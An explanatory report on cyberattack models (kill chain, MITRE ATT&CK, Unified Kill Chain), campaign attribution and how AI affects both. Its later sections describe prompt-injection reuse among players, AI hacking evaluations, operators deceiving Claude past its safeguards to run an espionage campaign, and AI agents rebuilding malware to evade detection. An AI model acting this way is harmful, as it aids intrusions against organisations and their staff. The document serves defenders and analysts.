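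A more directly relevant report they quote describes a group known as APT12, which used a backdoor called RIPTIDE from March 2011 to May 2014. In June 2014 the security firm Arbor Networks published a description of the backdoor. Another firm, FireEye, then saw its protocols and text strings change so much that it named the new version HIGHTIDE. In August somebody sent a Taiwanese ministry a malicious Word document that exploited a flaw catalogued in 2012. Three years of reuse had given defenders plenty to recognise, and the group changed the backdoor soon after their knowledge became public. It apparently saw no need to replace the exploit. This fits the 2011 argument well, including its point that defenders have to keep up.

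When attackers reuse something from an earlier attack, only defenders who know about that attack can recognize it. Companies buy threat intelligence partly for its lists of indicators from attacks on others. But Di Tizio and colleagues cite a comparison of two paid services that had very few indicators in common, although they tracked the same 22 APT groups. Other researchers found little overlap among feeds and many false positives. A group can therefore reuse a server against a second victim that has no record of it. Reuse is most dependable as a warning when the same company is the target both times, as Lockheed Martin was.

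Attackers also learn between attempts. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) examines players who attacked one another with prompt injection. After a successful attack, the targets revised their defences, and a large share also used the attack against other players, often within hours. Most of those who reused it were already active attackers. Among targets who had made no attacks before, a successful attack raised the probability of reuse by only 0.4 percentage points compared with a failed one, against 17.4 points among those who had made 50 or more. These players are very different from espionage groups, but the result suggests that a method that works can spread before the next defender hears of it. If AI makes new tools cheap enough, attackers may also have little reason to keep the old ones.

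### Who has the advantage

Others had made a similar case before 2011. According to *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009), defenders face a dilemma because an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organisation, but intruders also face one because the defender needs to detect only one sign of them to begin responding. Somebody is more likely to notice the intruder as the intruder spreads to more machines.

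Bejtlich's version claims less than the kill chain argument, since detecting an intruder is only the first step in removing one. He also admitted that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see. The team often can't control this, because other departments own the computers.

Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a security mailing list, objected to the defender's dilemma on grounds of cost. Attackers have limited resources and can't invest equally in every possible exploit, backdoor and control channel, so they choose the ones that work in the most situations. Guido thought this was as true of APT groups as of mass malware. He was also promoting a product built on the idea, but the point about budgets is reasonable and explains why reuse happens. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* describes both sides in terms of resource costs, where the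 defender has to make one necessary resource too expensive, while the attacker has to find an affordable alternative for every resource.

The two dilemmas are compatible. An attacker has to complete all the necessary phases of one attempt, and a defender has to stop every attempt. This structure favours the defender in a single attempt, but favours the attacker over enough attempts unless the defences improve. "No inherent advantage" is right in the limited sense that the phases alone don't decide who wins. It doesn't mean that the two sides, or their losses, are equal in practice. An attacker may lose a server and a few days' work when an attempt fails, while a company can lose its designs when its defences fail once.

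Defenders do have one advantage in learning from a failed attack. An attacker whose backdoor never reports back knows that something went wrong but may not know at which phase, while the defender has the file and can study it. A defender who blocks the file without studying it loses this advantage. Companies also can't learn from intrusions they haven't noticed, and Mandiant's espionage cases typically went unnoticed for about four months.

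### How good the evidence is

Hutchins and colleagues support their claims with the illustration of three attempts over seven months and the case study of three more in March 2009. The defenders blocked all six. These examples show that a team can use what it learns from one attempt to stop another, but they don't show how often this works, because the authors chose cases from their own experience and give no count of intrusions that succeeded or went undetected. They conclude that the adversary in the case study would have to avoid every known indicator to succeed from then on, but they report no later attempt that would test this.

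The best numbers concern patching, one course of action at one phase. Di Tizio and colleagues reconstructed, month by month, which versions of five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader, a company would have had installed under different update policies, and compared them with the versions each APT campaign could exploit. A company that installed every update immediately would have had odds of compromise 4.9 times lower than one that waited a month, and 9.1 times lower than one that waited three months. But between 14% and 33% of the campaigns could still have compromised the company that updated immediately. A company that installed only the updates that fixed publicly known flaws would have skipped 88% of updates, and its odds would not have differed significantly from those of a company that installed them all with a similar delay.

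This is good evidence that a mitigation at a single phase can make a large difference but still leave many attacks unstopped. The calculation is biased towards the defender because it holds the attackers' past choices fixed, so a group that finds Office patched never switches to another exploit or a stolen password. Also, 190 of the campaigns involved no reported software flaw, so patching would not have stopped them.

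There is much less evidence for planning defences phase by phase. Eight security professionals tried the cost model in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs*. All thought that seeing the required resources would make people more aware of the threat, and one was especially struck that denying a single resource would stop the whole attack. Some said that many of the resources are impossible to deny. These are opinions from people who had just been shown how to use the tool. None of these studies compares companies that organise their defences around the kill chain with similar companies that don't, so they can't show how much of Lockheed Martin's success came from the model and how much from having a skilled team with good records.

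## How far the kill chain is the standard model of a single attack

People often call the kill chain the de facto standard for describing a cyberattack, meaning that most of the field uses it although no authority requires it. It comes close to this as a shared vocabulary, since trainers teach its phases widely and people outside the profession have used them to explain attacks. As a daily working tool, it has largely given way to ATT&CK, which is also not a formal standard. ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation.

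### Who uses the kill chain

Three years after the model appeared, the Senate Commerce Committee's staff used it to explain the Target breach. According to The IT Law Wiki, their report called the framework "widely used" by security professionals in government and business, and concluded that Target had missed several opportunities along the chain to stop the attackers. The report is good evidence of a shared vocabulary, because the staff expected politicians to follow the phases, but weaker evidence of how analysts work, because the staff were explaining a past attack from published accounts, not responding to one in progress.

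For *Cybersecurity in practice* (2024), Muller, a researcher at King's College London, observed security organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain between 2018 and 2020, and interviewed practitioners in eight countries. Muller found that governments and companies use the kill chain widely in training and that it shapes how they collect intelligence about attackers. The head of Norway's national incident response team called it "a way of thinking".

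That way of thinking affects where people look. In one of Muller's examples, an analyst who finds newly installed malware looks next for command and control, because that is the next phase, and may overlook other ways the intruder is moving through the network.

Muller uses a broad measure, though. The article is about a general habit of dividing an attacker's behaviour into stages and matching defences to them, which Muller finds in every later model, including ATT&CK. By this measure, an analyst who has never filled in the seven phases still follows the logic of the kill chain. But Muller names ATT&CK, "the current industry standard", as the framework people use most to understand and communicate how attacks work.

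In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Approximate Automated Campaign Analysis with Density Based Clustering*, Falconieri (2018) goes further and says that companies rarely use kill chain models. The full 2011 method requires experienced analysts to sort the evidence from each attack into phases by hand and then compare the attacks. Falconieri thinks that only large companies with a strong interest in intelligence, such as Lockheed Martin, can afford this.

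The figures offer little support for this claim. Falconieri cites a survey in which 75% of respondents considered threat intelligence critical but only 27% said their teams had fully embraced it. The survey covers threat intelligence in general, not the kill chain, and Falconieri admits to having no exact number for companies that use the Lockheed Martin method. Falconieri was also building software to automate the work, and so had a reason to emphasise how laborious it is by hand. Still, the explanation is plausible and compatible with Muller's findings, because a company can teach its staff the seven phases quickly and never have time to reconstruct all of them for a real attack.

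Nobody seems to have properly counted how many people use the kill chain. In *Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK, and the Diamond Model*, a dissertation at Royal Holloway, Ferazza (2022) calls the three models in the title the most widely used for analysing intrusions. But Ferazza found that security companies publish their research without saying in detail which model they used or what they gained from it.

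The evidence for daily use of ATT&CK is better, partly because software makers have built it into their products. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* describes a security product in which anyone who writes or edits a detection rule can label it with a tactic and technique from a menu. The menu lists only the categories in ATT&CK version 19, released in April 2026. This is one company's product, but it shows analysts encountering ATT&CK in their ordinary work rather than in training.

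Howard (2026), in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, calls ATT&CK the "de facto standard" for representing and sharing information about how adversaries operate. MITRE (2026) calls it a "global gold standard", but MITRE owns ATT&CK. Howard's judgement carries more weight because Howard supports the kill chain. Howard still thinks blocking attackers phase by phase is the right idea, but as recently as 2025 would have called it a failed strategy for most organisations, because only the largest could afford it.

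Some teachers use both models. Portland State University's *Adversary Models*, a page from a 2026 course, tells students to use the kill chain for the overall progress of an intrusion and ATT&CK to label each technique.

The kill chain is not a formal standard, which would have an agreed text and a body responsible for changing it. Muller lists several companies that have criticised, expanded or altered the kill chain, including Lockheed Martin itself, and nobody has the authority to say which version is correct. ATT&CK does have one official text, but MITRE decides what goes in it, and since February 2026 an independent council has advised on its upkeep. The kill chain comes closest to formal status in STIX, a format for exchanging threat information that the standards body OASIS has adopted. STIX has a field for recording an attack's phase, but the sender can choose whose list of phases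 to use.

### Tactics and techniques

MITRE started ATT&CK in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside Windows networks. It therefore began with the part of an attack that the kill chain describes least, the time after the intruder has got in. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the levels of the catalogue:

- A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials (passwords and other proof of identity).
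- A technique is a way of achieving it, such as copying the credentials that a computer has stored.
- A sub-technique is a more specific version, such as copying them from a particular protected store in Windows.
- A procedure is what a real attacker did, for example using PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, to read them out of the memory of a certain program.

In the current version of MITRE's catalogue, released on 13 October, the part that covers company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). MITRE's staff draw them mainly from public reports of real attacks and revise the catalogue twice a year. The catalogue is therefore far more concrete than the kill chain's seven phases, but it can't include methods that nobody has noticed or that victims have kept to themselves.

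Even this level of detail is often too general to tell a defender what to block. Howard asks what firewall rule anyone could write against "PowerShell", which administrators use for legitimate work. To write a useful rule, a defender needs to know the attacker's procedure, and until recently ATT&CK contained few procedures. Howard reports that Tidal Cyber has used a language model to collect about 20,000 from public reports. He advises the company, so his description of it as a "game changer" needs some caution, but the shortage of procedures is a real problem.

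ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, although MITRE's charts list them from reconnaissance to impact, like a longer kill chain. MITRE explains that an adversary's immediate goals change during an operation and that a single intrusion may not involve every tactic. Infosec Institute's *How to Use the MITRE ATT&CK® Framework* adds that attackers skip some tactics and return to others several times. An intruder might look around the network, steal a password, log in to a second machine, and then look around again from there. In ATT&CK, these steps are discovery, credential access, lateral movement and discovery again.

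The April 2026 revision of ATT&CK shows why a tactic is not the same as a phase. Until then ATT&CK had a tactic called Defense Evasion, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes as avoiding detection throughout an attack. An intruder has a reason to hide at every stage, so the tactic has no natural position in a sequence. It had also grown to more than 40 techniques. Howard quotes two MITRE staff members, Allison Henao and Alice Koeninger, who wrote that it had become "something of a catch-all".

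MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announced two replacements, Stealth and Defense Impairment. In Stealth, the adversary tries to make its actions look like normal activity and, as MITRE's *Stealth* puts it, leaves "defensive systems intact". In Defense Impairment, the adversary interferes with the defences, for instance by turning off a firewall or changing its rules, so that, in MITRE's words, defenders "can't see or trust what's happening".

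The distinction is useful because the two call for different responses. A defender has to know what ordinary employees do in order to find an intruder who imitates one, while finding an intruder who has switched off a monitoring tool requires an alarm that goes off when the tool stops reporting.

D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* warned that many detection tools, response plans and reports would also need adjusting after the change. MITRE reassigned the identifier TA0005 from Defense Evasion to Stealth, so a 2025 report with that label may describe a disabled firewall, which an analyst would now file under Defense Impairment. Anyone who counts how often attackers use each tactic over several years has to correct for this, or Stealth will appear to have been more common before 2026 than it was.

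### The Unified Kill Chain

Pols tried to combine the order of the kill chain with the detail of ATT&CK. The result, which Microsoft dates to 2017 and describes as a collaboration with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University, is the Unified Kill Chain. It has 18 phases, which Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* divides into three larger stages:

| Stage | Phases |
|---|---|
| Initial foothold | Reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defence evasion, command and control |
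| Network propagation | Pivoting, discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access, lateral movement |
| Action on objectives | Collection, exfiltration, impact, objectives |

Most of the additions cover what happens after the intruder has got in. The 2011 model has one phase for everything after command and control, while Pols has ten. These include privilege escalation, in which the intruder gains more powerful rights on a system, and pivoting, in which the intruder sends traffic through a compromised machine to reach others that are not directly accessible from outside. *Unified Kill Chain*, a set of notes on Pols's paper, explains that pivoting has its own phase because it marks choke points, which an attacker has to pass through to get further.

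Pols also adds a phase for social engineering, which is manipulating people into doing something unsafe. Hutchins and colleagues knew that attackers deceive people, but their model includes deception only as part of the email that carries the malware. At the end of the chain, Pols separates the technical result of an attack from its purpose. Attackers may take a company's files out of the network in the exfiltration phase, while their objective is to win a contract or embarrass a government.

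The Unified Kill Chain, with its 18 phases, is closer to a checklist in a typical order than to a chain that every intruder must complete. Pols rejected the claim that an intruder has to complete all seven phases of the original model, and that claim would be hard to defend for 18, since many intruders never destroy anything or exploit a software flaw. An analyst therefore has to work out for each attack which phases occurred and which of them depended on which. According to the notes, defenders should also give priority to phases that occur often, instead of always trying to stop an attack as early as possible.

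Defence evasion is an awkward fit here too. Pols places it seventh, before the intruder has started to explore the network, although an intruder may have more to hide later. The 2017 model also treats defence evasion as a single phase, while ATT&CK now splits it into two tactics.

### One intrusion in all three models

An invented case illustrates the differences. An intruder wants an engineering company's drawings for a new valve. The intruder finds an accountant's name and telephone number online, calls pretending to be from the IT department, and persuades the accountant to read out a password and a one-time login code. The intruder logs in to the company's remote access page, searches the shared folders and finds an administrator's password written in a document. The intruder uses that password to log in to the server that holds the drawings, turns off the server's activity log and copies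 the drawings to an online storage account. The intruder never uses malware or exploits a software flaw.

| What the intruder does | Kill chain | ATT&CK tactic | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the accountant | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Obtains the password by telephone | No clear phase | Reconnaissance | Social engineering |
| Logs in remotely | No clear phase | Initial Access | Persistence, at a stretch |
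| Searches folders and finds the administrator's password | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Credential Access | Discovery, credential access |
| Logs in to the server | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement | Lateral movement |
| Turns off the activity log | Actions on objectives | Defense Impairment | Defence evasion |
| Copies the drawings out | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration | Collection, exfiltration, objectives |

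The kill chain is the least informative here. An analyst could call the telephone call "delivery" and the login "exploitation", but the attacker delivered no file and ran no code. Nothing in the attack fits weaponization or installation, and the remote session serves as command and control without any backdoor. Four of the seven rows then fall into the final phase, where the defenders had most of their chances to notice something. Malone raised much the same difficulty about insiders. An analyst who takes the seven phases too literally may also spend days looking for a backdoor that doesn't exist.

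ATT&CK has a place for every row, but a list of tactics doesn't record how the events depended on one another. The intruder could reach the server only because of the document in the shared folder, so deleting that document would have stopped this attack. Turning off the activity log was optional, yet in a plain list Credential Access and Defense Impairment look equally important. Many analysts add times and draw arrows between the events, but they are then adding a chain that ATT&CK doesn't provide.

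ATT&CK also puts the telephone call under reconnaissance, because its technique "Phishing for Information" covers tricking people into revealing information. This is logical, but a manager who reads "reconnaissance" in a report might not realise that the accountant had already handed over the password.

The Unified Kill Chain keeps a sequence of phases and has one that fits the telephone call, but none that fits logging in well. *The Unified Kill Chain*, a personal summary of the model, defines persistence as any access, action or change that gives the attacker a lasting presence, and a working password barely meets this definition. The case also departs from the model's order, because the intruder interferes with the log after moving to the server, while the model places that step earlier. This coding leaves eight of the 18 phases empty, and careful analysts might well disagree about whether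 using the administrator's password also counts as privilege escalation.

A short account for the company's directors would be better in ordinary prose, because the kill chain would need too much explanation. The company would do best to use ATT&CK to check whether its tools could detect a similar intruder. To decide which single change would have prevented the theft, someone would have to diagram which steps of the attack depended on which others, whichever model's labels they used.

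### Measuring what AI can do in each phase

Researchers who measure how well AI models can hack also use attack phases. A test of isolated puzzles may show that a model can find a flaw in a program, but not whether this removes a real obstacle for an attacker. An attacker who can already buy a working exploit gains little from a model that writes one, but may gain a lot from a model that can navigate an unfamiliar network.

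Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point. The researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence group, and selected seven typical kinds of attack. In each kind, they looked for phases that normally require a lot of time, money or expertise, and asked whether AI could reduce these demands. They then used 50 challenges to test AI on skills from different parts of the chain, including reconnaissance, exploitation, writing malware and avoiding detection.

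They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50. The researchers concluded that models of that time were unlikely, on their own, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That finding is out of date, since the model dates from December 2024, but the method is still useful because knowing that AI has become good at reconnaissance helps a defender more than a single score for "hacking" does.

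The challenges test skills separately, so they can't show whether a model could carry out an attack from beginning to end. Using the scores as the phase probabilities in Anterola and colleagues' formula would also be a mistake, because the share of challenges a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested AI agents on whole attack sequences in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), using a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to reach the goal. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22. In April the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

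Unlike separate challenges, this kind of test measures whether a model can use what it found in one step to carry out the next. But if a model gets stuck at step ten, the test can't show what it could have done at step twenty. The simulated network also had no defenders responding to the attack, while the kill chain is mostly about what happens when defenders interfere. The result therefore shows only that a model could complete a long chain without interference.

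A real operation suggests that both kinds of test matter. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes an espionage operation of September 2025, probably linked to China, against about 30 organisations. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in phases from reconnaissance and exploitation to lateral movement and exfiltration. They divided the attacks into separate tasks and wrote prompts that got round the model's safeguards, and the agents then did most of the work with little human involvement. A model that can't complete a whole chain alone can still be dangerous if a person connects the phases.

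## How separate attacks are linked into a campaign

ATT&CK lists the espionage operation of September 2025 as one campaign, although the operators attacked about 30 organisations separately. A kill chain could describe each attack, but it would not show that the attacks were connected. Analysts need evidence of a connection, and how much they need depends partly on what they mean by a campaign.

### What counts as a campaign

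Hutchins and colleagues find campaigns by comparing the kill chains of several intrusions. Analysts set out the indicators from each intrusion phase by phase and look for those that recur. The most consistent ones are the campaign's key indicators, which defenders should deal with first because they will probably appear in the next attempt. A campaign may cover years of activity by one persistent adversary. Analysts don't have to know who the adversary is, because they mainly want to learn how the intruders operate. Cloppert explained in the SANS series that the team preferred "campaign" to "adversary" because it was modelling a group of linked intrusions, including failed ones, rather than an individual.

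MITRE's *Campaigns* defines a campaign as any grouping of intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. The definition does not include shared indicators. MITRE's *Campaign Schema* requires dates for the first and last sightings, with a published source for both.

MITRE applies its definition of a campaign loosely in ATT&CK. C0015 is a single five-day intrusion in which the attackers used ransomware, malware that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. It is not a campaign by Lockheed Martin's standard. C0017 covers break-ins at six or more American state governments between May 2021 and February 2022, and MITRE describes its goals as unknown. An ATT&CK campaign can therefore be one attack, or several whose common objective nobody has established.

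The STIX format, defined in OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), distinguishes campaigns, threat actors and intrusion sets, which people often confuse. A campaign is a set of attacks over a period of time against specific targets, usually with a clear objective. The threat actor is the person or group responsible. An intrusion set is all the behaviour and resources that analysts believe one organisation directs. It may last for many years and span several campaigns with different purposes. Analysts can assign a new attack to an intrusion set without knowing who is behind it.

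OASIS illustrates this with an invented country, Franistan, that wants to influence an election in Branistan. In one campaign, attackers put false information on a Branistan party's website. In another, starting a month later, they flood the party's servers with traffic. The campaigns have different objectives but belong to the same intrusion set and threat actor. Lockheed Martin's analysts would have treated them as one campaign if the indicators matched, and might have missed the connection if they didn't. A campaign as Hutchins and colleagues define it is closer to a STIX intrusion set, so comparing counts of "campaigns" from different sources requires checking how each source defines the term.

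Recording the campaign separately from the actor also helps analysts show what they don't know. Older guidance from the STIX Project recommends giving a new campaign a placeholder actor and filling in the details as they emerge. For example, if one person registered all the domains in an attack, analysts can add that person with low confidence, then raise the confidence if other evidence ties the person to a professional team. The guidance also warns against naming a campaign after its malware. Netcat is a common networking tool, so "the Netcat campaign" could refer to almost anyone's attacks.

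In OASIS's *Definitions for Campaigns, Intrusion Sets and Threat Actors*, a mailing-list discussion about STIX, one participant argued that a campaign should group intrusion sets or threat actors rather than be built directly from indicators. That would be tidier, but a company that has just received two similar emails usually has only the indicators.

### Three emails in March 2009

Two more emails followed the one of 3 March 2009 about AIAA nominations. On 4 March, different people at Lockheed Martin received a message from the same Yahoo address, welcoming them to a missile defence conference. On 23 March, a new sender sent another set of recipients an email with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup", no text and a PowerPoint file attached.

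Hutchins and colleagues list the indicators from all three:

| Phase | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March | Emails with a shared indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients, AIAA form | New recipients, AIAA conference document | New recipients, celebrity slides | None |
| Weaponization | Simple encryption, key 1 | Same encryption, key 1 | Same encryption, key 2 | All three |
| Delivery | Sender A, IP address X | Sender A, IP address Y | Sender B, IP address Y | 3 and 4 March; 4 and 23 March |
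| Exploitation | Acrobat flaw | Same flaw, same code | New PowerPoint flaw | 3 and 4 March |
| Installation | Installer and backdoor | Same files | Same files | All three |
| Command and control | Server Z | Server Z | Server Z | All three |
| Actions on objectives | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | None |

The 3 and 4 March emails share an indicator in five phases, the 3 and 23 March emails in three, and the 4 and 23 March emails in four. The encryption, installed files and C2 server are the same in all three, which makes them the key indicators.

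The PowerPoint file exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged it ten days later and released a patch on 12 May, seven weeks after the email. On 23 March, the defenders therefore had no patch to install and no description of the exploit to search for. The subject line was also unrelated to aerospace. Hutchins and colleagues report that the team identified and blocked the email because its indicators overlapped with those of the earlier two.

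The paper doesn't say which indicator raised the alarm, but the order of the phases narrows the possibilities. Analysts had to unpack the file or run it before they could see that the installer, the backdoor and the server matched those used earlier. When the new email arrived, they could check only the sender's IP address and the encryption in the attachment. The IP address had first appeared in the email of 4 March, which the defenders had blocked. If they had deleted that email without studying it, they could have compared only the encryption, and the attackers had changed its key.

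The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number of matching phases suggests. Installation and command and control both match because the attackers reused one backdoor, which presumably contained the server's address, so the two matches are not independent. In weaponization, the email of 23 March shares only the encryption method, which the Lockheed Martin team called trivial and another group might also have chosen. The shared server is stronger evidence, since unrelated groups would seldom control their backdoors from the same machine.

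The case shows that linking attacks can help defenders stop an exploit that nobody has seen before. It is a single success selected for the paper, so it can't show how often this happens, and the paper doesn't report how many legitimate emails matched the same indicators.

It would also be hard for the team to find out how many attacks by the same people it missed. If the attackers had sent a fourth email with a new sender, exploit, backdoor and server, the team would have attributed it to somebody else or not noticed it. When analysts define a campaign by shared indicators, they include only attacks that share them, so the adversary will always appear to reuse tools and infrastructure.

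### How much overlap is enough

Cloppert wrote for SANS that there is no objective threshold for calling linked intrusions a campaign. The team's guideline, based on experience, was that three or more attempts probably belong to one campaign if they share indicators that are fairly distinctive, hard for the adversary to change and spread over several phases.

Distinctive indicators reduce the risk of coincidence, and indicators that are difficult to change stay useful for longer. Matches in several phases help to rule out the possibility that two groups merely share a supplier. Both may have bought the same backdoor, but they are less likely to also send it from the same mail account. Analysts need to see several intrusion attempts because they often can't tell which details matter until those details recur. Cloppert's examples of such details include a stray piece of text inside a backdoor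 and a web request that is malformed in the same way every time.

Few indicators are both distinctive and difficult to change. An IP address may point to a single machine but is easy to replace. Hiding malware behind a genuine document is a lasting habit, but many groups do it. The Lockheed Martin team linked the emails of 3 and 4 March without waiting for a third attempt, which was reasonable because the two matched in five phases.

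To update the odds that two attacks have the same author, an analyst can multiply them by the chance of seeing a shared feature if the author is the same, divided by the chance of seeing it if the authors are different. A distinctive feature raises the odds more because different authors are less likely to share it.

- Both attackers used a popular public tool. If the chance of this match is 0.5 for the same author and 0.1 for different authors, the ratio is 5. The odds rise to 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%.
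- Both attackers used an unusual method of encryption. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.001, the ratio is 500. The odds rise to 5 to 1, about 83%.
- Both matches occur. If they are independent, the ratio is 2,500 and the odds are 25 to 1, about 96%.

The last step would be wrong for a backdoor and the server address built into it, because one match almost guarantees the other.

Cloppert preferred to test a set of indicators by prediction. The analysts probably chose well if the indicators pick out similar attacks in the future, and badly if they pick out innocent activity or attacks whose TTPs have little in common. The indicators from 3 and 4 March 2009 passed this test on 23 March.

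The test shows that the indicators are useful, but not that one adversary is behind the attacks. Indicators taken from a popular tool will predict many attacks by unrelated people. Checking that the TTPs are consistent removes some of these false links, but unrelated attackers can learn the same TTPs from the same manual. The researchers who studied C0015 thought the intruders were probably following a widely circulated playbook from the Conti ransomware group.

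A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the adversary may have stopped attacking or changed its methods. Cloppert had seen some adversaries use the same delivery and C2 servers for years. Others began to vary their delivery servers but kept choosing the same kinds of target and packing their files the same way. A type of indicator can also remain useful when its value changes, as the encryption key's did in March 2009. Analysts have to keep revising their description of a campaign to be able to predict attacks from it.

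### How links go wrong

Caltagirone and colleagues warn that analysts may group unrelated attacks because the attackers used the same public tool or rented space from the same hosting company. MITRE lists a 2019 campaign called Frankenstein, in which unidentified attackers combined unrelated open-source tools. Any of those tools could link the attackers to everyone else who had downloaded it. A shared developer causes similar confusion because, as Caltagirone and colleagues point out, the features that reveal who wrote a piece of malware may not reveal who is using it.

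Domains can also change hands. In a campaign that researchers identified in September 2022, attackers re-registered the C2 domains of an older piece of malware called ANDROMEDA. Computers in Ukraine that still had the old infection contacted these domains, and the attackers sent further malware to some of those computers. The attackers' tools and tactics were closer to those of Turla, an espionage group, but an analyst who relied on the domain names would have blamed ANDROMEDA's original operators.

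Some attackers leave false evidence on purpose. According to heise's *Vibe malware*, suspected North Korean groups have inserted pieces of Russian code into their malware. AI may make such imitation easier. In Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, the security company's researchers used Claude Opus 4 and their published analysis of the espionage group Earth Alux to try to recreate capabilities like those of the group's toolkit. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* describes the result as partial malicious code, so an imitator would still have to finish it. An imitator who relies on published reports also can't copy details that analysts haven't published.

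One false link can lead to many others. Suppose a company has correctly linked five espionage emails. A sixth email shares only a hosting address with them and really comes from credit-card thieves. The analysts add it to the campaign and start searching for its sender and backdoor too. They find 20 more emails from the thieves this way and add those as well. The campaign now contains 26 emails, only five of them from the spies, and the analysts may conclude that the spies have taken up credit-card fraud. Caltagirone and colleagues therefore expect analysts to regroup their attacks from time to time.

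The risk of false links grows with the number of attacks being compared. A thousand attacks form 499,500 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares an indicator by coincidence, analysts will start with about 50 false links.

A strict rule for linking attacks reduces false links but misses more real ones. In one example by Caltagirone and colleagues, attacks belong together only if they follow the same three-step process and share an IP address and a file hash. The three emails of March 2009 would meet this rule, but the attacks in Operation Ghost, a campaign that began in 2013, might not. In that campaign, the Russian group APT29 used new families of malware and set up separate C2 infrastructure for each victim, so victims who compared server addresses would have found none in common.

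Researchers also disagree about whether to group related attacks into one campaign, and they change their minds. They found that some of the infrastructure behind Operation Spalax, a campaign against Colombian organisations, overlapped with earlier campaigns, including one that others had attributed to a known group, but they saw enough differences to report it separately. In 2020, researchers noted that Operation Dream Job resembled two other operations in its fake job offers and code, and by 2022 they were treating all three as one.

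### Whether AI makes indicators too cheap to change

Analysts link separate attacks largely by finding what the attackers reused. If an AI model can rewrite a backdoor in minutes, an attacker's successive attacks may have less in common.

The September 2025 operation is the best-known case of AI doing most of an attacker's work. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators mostly approved decisions, such as when to start exploiting a flaw and which data to take. In one example, they spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours.

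A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002.

The group's tools were mostly standard open-source programs for testing security, such as network scanners and password crackers. If two victims had compared evidence from their attacks, much of it could have come from any attacker, or from a consultant hired to test their networks. Anthropic could connect the attacks because it saw the accounts and instructions behind them. But it could see only what the group did with Claude, and it published no list of IP addresses or hashes, so other defenders can't use the report to search their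 own records for the group or easily check that the attacks belong together.

This is limited evidence that attackers can vary their tools with little effort, because Anthropic does not report that Claude gave each victim a different set of malware. The attacks would have been hard for outsiders to link because the tools were so common, which was already a problem before AI.

Lists of techniques would not have helped much either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that the researchers considered only a medium risk. The campaign's most distinctive feature was the way the group had an AI agent chain the techniques together, and a list would have left that out because ATT&CK had no label for it.

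Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, gives better evidence that attackers can vary their attacks with little effort. One group, GTG-20006, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If the products could, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it, then put it on disposable servers. Other automated workflows registered domains and set up the servers for phishing. File hashes, domains and server addresses had become very easy for this group to replace.

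Changing the malware didn't hide the group's targets or method, so Anthropic could still recognise it. Anthropic attributed the activity to Russian espionage, consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. The group repeatedly targeted Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. It reached them in an unusual way, by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests' traffic. Microsoft had published a report on this method in July 2026. A single victim would have seen much less of the targets and method than Anthropic did.

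Malware that avoids detection can still be linked to earlier attacks. The agents rebuilt the malware until security products stopped recognising it, but they were modifying an existing toolkit, so a new version may still contain enough old code for an analyst to connect it with the previous one. Arctic Wolf, a security company, found such overlap in NyxStealer, a family of password-stealing malware whose makers had used AI. The variants shared much of their code and a folder name, and the researchers could trace the family through six generations.

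NyxStealer was in a collection of 22,331 malicious files, dating from February 2025 to February 2026, that showed signs of AI use. Signature-based anti-virus products had missed 39% of them when Arctic Wolf collected them. The company gives no equivalent figure for malware written without AI, so it is unclear whether 39% is unusually high. It also found the files by searching for traces of AI, so the sample excludes attackers who had removed those traces from their code.

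Those traces are a new kind of indicator. They include file names that begin with "deepseek_", after the Chinese model DeepSeek, and citation marks that the model added during a web search and the attacker forgot to remove. About 7% of the files contained a key for using an AI service. Because each key belongs to one account, finding the same key in two files could be strong evidence that they are linked. But Anthropic found that attackers often steal these keys, and investigators who trace a stolen key find another victim.

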